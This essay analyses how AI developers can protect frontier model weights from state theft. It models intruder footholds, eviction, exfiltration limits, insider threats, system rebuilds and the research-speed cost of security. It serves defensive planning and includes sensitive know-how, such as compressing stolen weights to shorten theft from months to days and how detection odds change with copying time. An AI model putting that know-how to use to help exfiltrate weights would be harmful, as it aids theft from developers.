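### Why eviction and slow copying work together

If the theft takes three months, cutting the average foothold from 12 months to three lowers the attacker's chance of success from 52% to 12%, while lengthening re-entry from six months to nine lowers it only to 45%. A shorter foothold makes the attacker less likely to be inside when the model appears and less likely to stay inside long enough to finish.

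Regularly evicting intruders helps much less when the theft is quick, because an attacker that gets back in for an hour can still succeed. Slowing the copying also does little unless someone removes the intruder before the copy is complete. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its systems therefore makes each eviction more useful, provided the limit makes the theft slow.

Limits on outgoing data may delay a theft by less than the three months or more that *AI 2027* assumes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could compress a model far more than developers do for ordinary use. A thief can accept a copy that needs further training before it works well, whereas a developer needs one that runs immediately. In the paper's main test, a model compressed 16-fold lost only 1.6% accuracy on a general knowledge test after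 this retraining. The paper estimated that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

That test used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues saw signs that larger models might be easier to compress, but did not demonstrate full recovery of a frontier model.

The paper's calculation assumes a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 2%, a thief has a 16% chance of copying for 90 days unnoticed. If compression cuts the job to six days, the chance rises to 89%. A developer should therefore base its limits on the size of the smallest useful copy of a model rather than the original file. Of the defences tested, the paper favours a hidden mark in the weights that would identify a stolen copy. This requires few resources but does not slow the theft.

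### Footholds that nobody finds

A few long footholds can raise the chance of theft even if the average length stays the same. Suppose nine in ten footholds last one month and the rest last 21 months. The average is still three months, and with R at nine the attacker is still inside a quarter of the time. But the long footholds account for 70% of that time, so the chance of a three-month theft is 16% instead of 9%. The developer may also underestimate the average, because it can measure the length of a foothold only after finding it.

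An undetected foothold raises the risk of theft even more. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker has access that no eviction will remove, its overall chance of a three-month theft is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 18%, double the 9% it would otherwise be. A developer that already evicts most intruders quickly may therefore gain more by searching for any it has missed than by evicting the others faster.

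Extra footholds help the attacker only if the developer would not remove them all together. If each foothold has an independent 9% chance of being enough, three give the attacker a 25% chance that at least one will be, and ten give a 62% chance. But if all ten rely on the same stolen login, the developer may remove them all after finding one, and the chance stays near 9%.

An informant on a developer's staff can remain after hackers are evicted, and may keep useful access for years unless the developer limits what each person can reach. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), American authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The charge doesn't involve model weights, but it shows why a developer must also guard against its own staff. *AI labs hire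 from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own employees. In a securities filing, Anthropic warned of job applicants with false identities and of pressure on employees after they join.

### Whether early security is wasted

The critique implies that delaying the theft of early models is useless, because a patient attacker never meant to steal them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted part of this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought securing weights did not matter much yet, since stealing GPT-4 without the method behind it would do little for China. He feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just as that research was about to speed up sharply.

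He still wanted developers to start at once, because he expected strong security to take years to build. It would need new hardware, new data centre designs and repeated testing. A developer that started too late would have to choose between building a model that China could steal and pausing while its lead shrank. Improving security gradually would also slow research less than a government crackdown from "a standing start".

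Others have given similar warnings about the time required. Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) contrasts the years needed to build secure data centres with the months between advances in AI. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a task force that aimed to give developers the option of SL5 within three years, which would mean by 2028. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner.

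The calculation supports both Aschenbrenner and the critique, because it separates building defences from using them. Suppose A is 12 months and R is six months under the developer's normal security, and strict security changes A to three months and R to nine. If the developer switches to strict security three months before finishing the decisive model, the chance of a three-month theft is 13%. Switching years earlier would lower the chance only to 9%, so the extra years of strict security would add little protection for that model. But the developer can switch in time only if it has already built the defences and trained people to use them.

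Early security also protects research methods. Aschenbrenner considered protecting these more urgent than protecting weights, because the methods for building the most powerful models already existed or would soon.

Some security specialists doubt that any amount of preparation would be enough. In one online exchange, a participant defined state-proof security as an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, thought this was impossible for a file in use and did not believe RAND's measures would achieve it. The same person predicted that companies would reject the necessary isolation and supplier controls, then adopt a weaker substitute and call it equivalent.

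The chance of theft within two years may be the wrong test for a model that matters for three months. Suppose the sceptic is right that a top-priority operation would have an 80% chance of stealing the weights within two years. If the monthly risk were constant, the chance in any three months would be only 18%. But a patient attacker may already be inside when the decisive period begins, so the risk is concentrated at the start of that period. If the sceptic is right, the developer can therefore still get useful short-term protection, but only if it can first remove existing intruders.

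Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives a different reason for valuing delay. It argues that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. In its preferred scenario, China cannot match the most important American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for AI. It also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

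If the AI race has no finish line, delaying a theft early on still helps, because each month without a copy leaves the rival a little weaker. But a developer that tries to keep its lead for longer also faces more attempts at theft. Even with strict security, an attacker that can copy the weights in a moment has an 80% chance of succeeding within 12 months, compared with 46% within three. If copying takes three months, the chance of success within 12 months is about 35%. These figures overstate the developer's loss, because a theft in the eleventh month would gain the attacker much less than one in the first.

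Anthropic's policy requests in the paper cover chips, distillation and exports of American AI, but not stronger protection for model weights. A stolen model could erase much of the lead Anthropic hopes to preserve. China would still be short of chips after a theft, which supports Anthropic's emphasis on export controls but doesn't justify leaving out weight security.

### When to raise security

A developer could keep strict security in place permanently, raise it when a model reaches a capability threshold, or rebuild its systems before an important training run. The table compares these policies for a three-month decisive period. Compared with basic security, strict security shortens the life of a foothold from 12 months to three and lengthens re-entry from six months to nine. A rebuild removes every foothold on the day it happens.

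| Policy | Theft takes a moment | Theft takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security throughout | 80% | 52% |
| Strict security from one month after the model is finished | 77% | 31% |
| Strict security from three months before it is finished | 54% | 13% |
| Strict security for years | 46% | 9% |
| Basic security, with a rebuild three months before it is finished | 61% | 27% |
| Strict security for years, with the same rebuild | 42% | 7% |

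Raising security after the model exists does almost nothing against a fast theft, because the attacker is already inside on the first day in two cases out of three. It helps more against a slow theft, which the developer may interrupt. Both results assume that the developer has the stricter measures ready. If it needs three months to introduce them, the attacker is as likely to succeed as under basic security.

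A threshold therefore has to apply to a model the developer expects to build, not only to one it has finished testing. Anthropic did something like this when it prepared stronger safeguards before Claude Opus 4. Companies may find this hard, because they would have to adopt safeguards before they had a model valuable enough to justify them.

A rebuild is most useful shortly before the weights exist. Under basic security, a rebuild a year before reduces the attacker's chance of a three-month theft only from 52% to 49%, while a rebuild one month before reduces it to 11%. If training takes three months, a rebuild just before it starts reduces the chance to the 27% in the table. A second check before the final weights are saved would help, since the intruder will have had three months to return.

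These results assume that the rebuild removes the attacker's foothold. If the developer rebuilds three months before the model is finished, the chance of a three-month theft is 27%, but it rises to 35% if the rebuild has a 30% chance of leaving the foothold in place. The developer would also have to avoid copying an infected tool to the new systems, which is difficult when researchers want to resume work the same day.

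An attacker that expects to be evicted may steal immediately, so the developer should keep the date of a rebuild secret and move or protect its most valuable existing models first.

### What security costs in research speed

AI companies compete on speed, so a security measure that slows research also reduces the lead it is meant to protect. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post quoted by AsiaOne that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

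OpenAI has since shown that it will give up some other work for security. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a person familiar with the matter. That was a large shift, but it doesn't show how much research slowed. Some OpenAI employees had complained for years that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI said it keeps the most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared code does not contain model weights.

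Much of the slowdown comes from restricting what employees can share. RAND's work on research secrets treats compartmentalisation, giving each employee only the information their work requires, as a central principle of security. But it can also stop a researcher from noticing that a colleague has already solved a problem. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security strong enough to keep out states would greatly slow research on AI safety as well as capabilities, so even a developer that wants time for safety work would have a shorter lead and make slower progress on safety during it.

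Public estimates of the total cost are little more than guesses. *After Mythos*, which the former White House official Brianna Rosen wrote with Covino, recommends a small pilot of secure inference to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost.

Aschenbrenner used a 10% slowdown as his example. He thought it might hurt one company competing against others, but that the United States would be better off if every American developer accepted the slowdown than if China stole everything. Miles Brundage, who formerly advised OpenAI on policy and wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, thinks a company could not tolerate a 50% slowdown, but that companies can raise security a little at a time.

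For a rough estimate, suppose a developer has a seven-month lead, the decisive period comes at the end of the next two years, and a successful three-month theft would erase the whole lead. Under basic security, the developer has a 48% chance of keeping the lead, so its expected lead is 3.4 months. With two years of strict security at a 10% slowdown, it would lose 2.4 months of progress but have a 91% chance of keeping the remaining 4.6. The expected lead is then 4.2 months, so strict security is worth the delay, as it would be at any slowdown below about 14%.

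Strict security that slows development too much to use for two years might be acceptable for six months. With a 50% slowdown, the developer would lose 12 months over two years and fall behind its rival even without a theft. If it used strict security only for the last six months, starting three months before the model was finished, it would lose three months. Its expected lead would then be 3.5 months, slightly better than with basic security.

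If strict security slows the developer by 10%, six months of it would leave an expected lead of 5.6 months, and two years would leave 4.2. This favours raising security late, provided the developer has prepared the measures and knows when to use them. The calculation overstates the damage from theft, because a thief short of chips would not gain the developer's whole lead. It also leaves out the harm from others who obtain the model, such as a terrorist group that buys a copy. That harm can make strict security worthwhile even when it shortens the lead.

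### Protecting a model whose importance is unknown

Late security looks much less attractive when the developer can't tell which model will be decisive. Suppose it builds a model every six months for two years, and each is equally likely to be decisive. If it wants six months of strict security around every model, it needs strict security for the full two years.

The developer could instead choose one of the four models to protect. At a 10% slowdown, choosing the decisive model gives an expected lead of 5.6 months, while choosing any other leaves the decisive model under basic security and gives 3.1 months. A random guess gives 3.7 months on average, less than the 4.2 from constant strict security. Selective protection is better only if the developer has more than about a 44% chance of choosing correctly.

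Developers know enough about their models in advance that they may do better than chance at guessing which one will be decisive, but visibly protecting only that model would also help the attacker choose. Developers could instead evict intruders and limit outgoing data at all times, and reserve the measures that slow researchers most for models that look unusually capable. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security is worth improving even where it can't stop the most capable states. These measures would also stop weaker attackers from stealing models that a patient state had chosen to ignore.

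Uncertainty about which model is decisive also delays an attacker that waits for proof before stealing. If it needs a month to recognise the decisive model, it can't complete a three-month theft within a three-month decisive period unless it starts copying before it is sure and risks its access on the wrong model. The chance of a momentary theft falls only from 80% to 76% under basic security, and from 46% to 40% under strict security. The developer therefore gains much more from the attacker's hesitation if it has also made copying slow.
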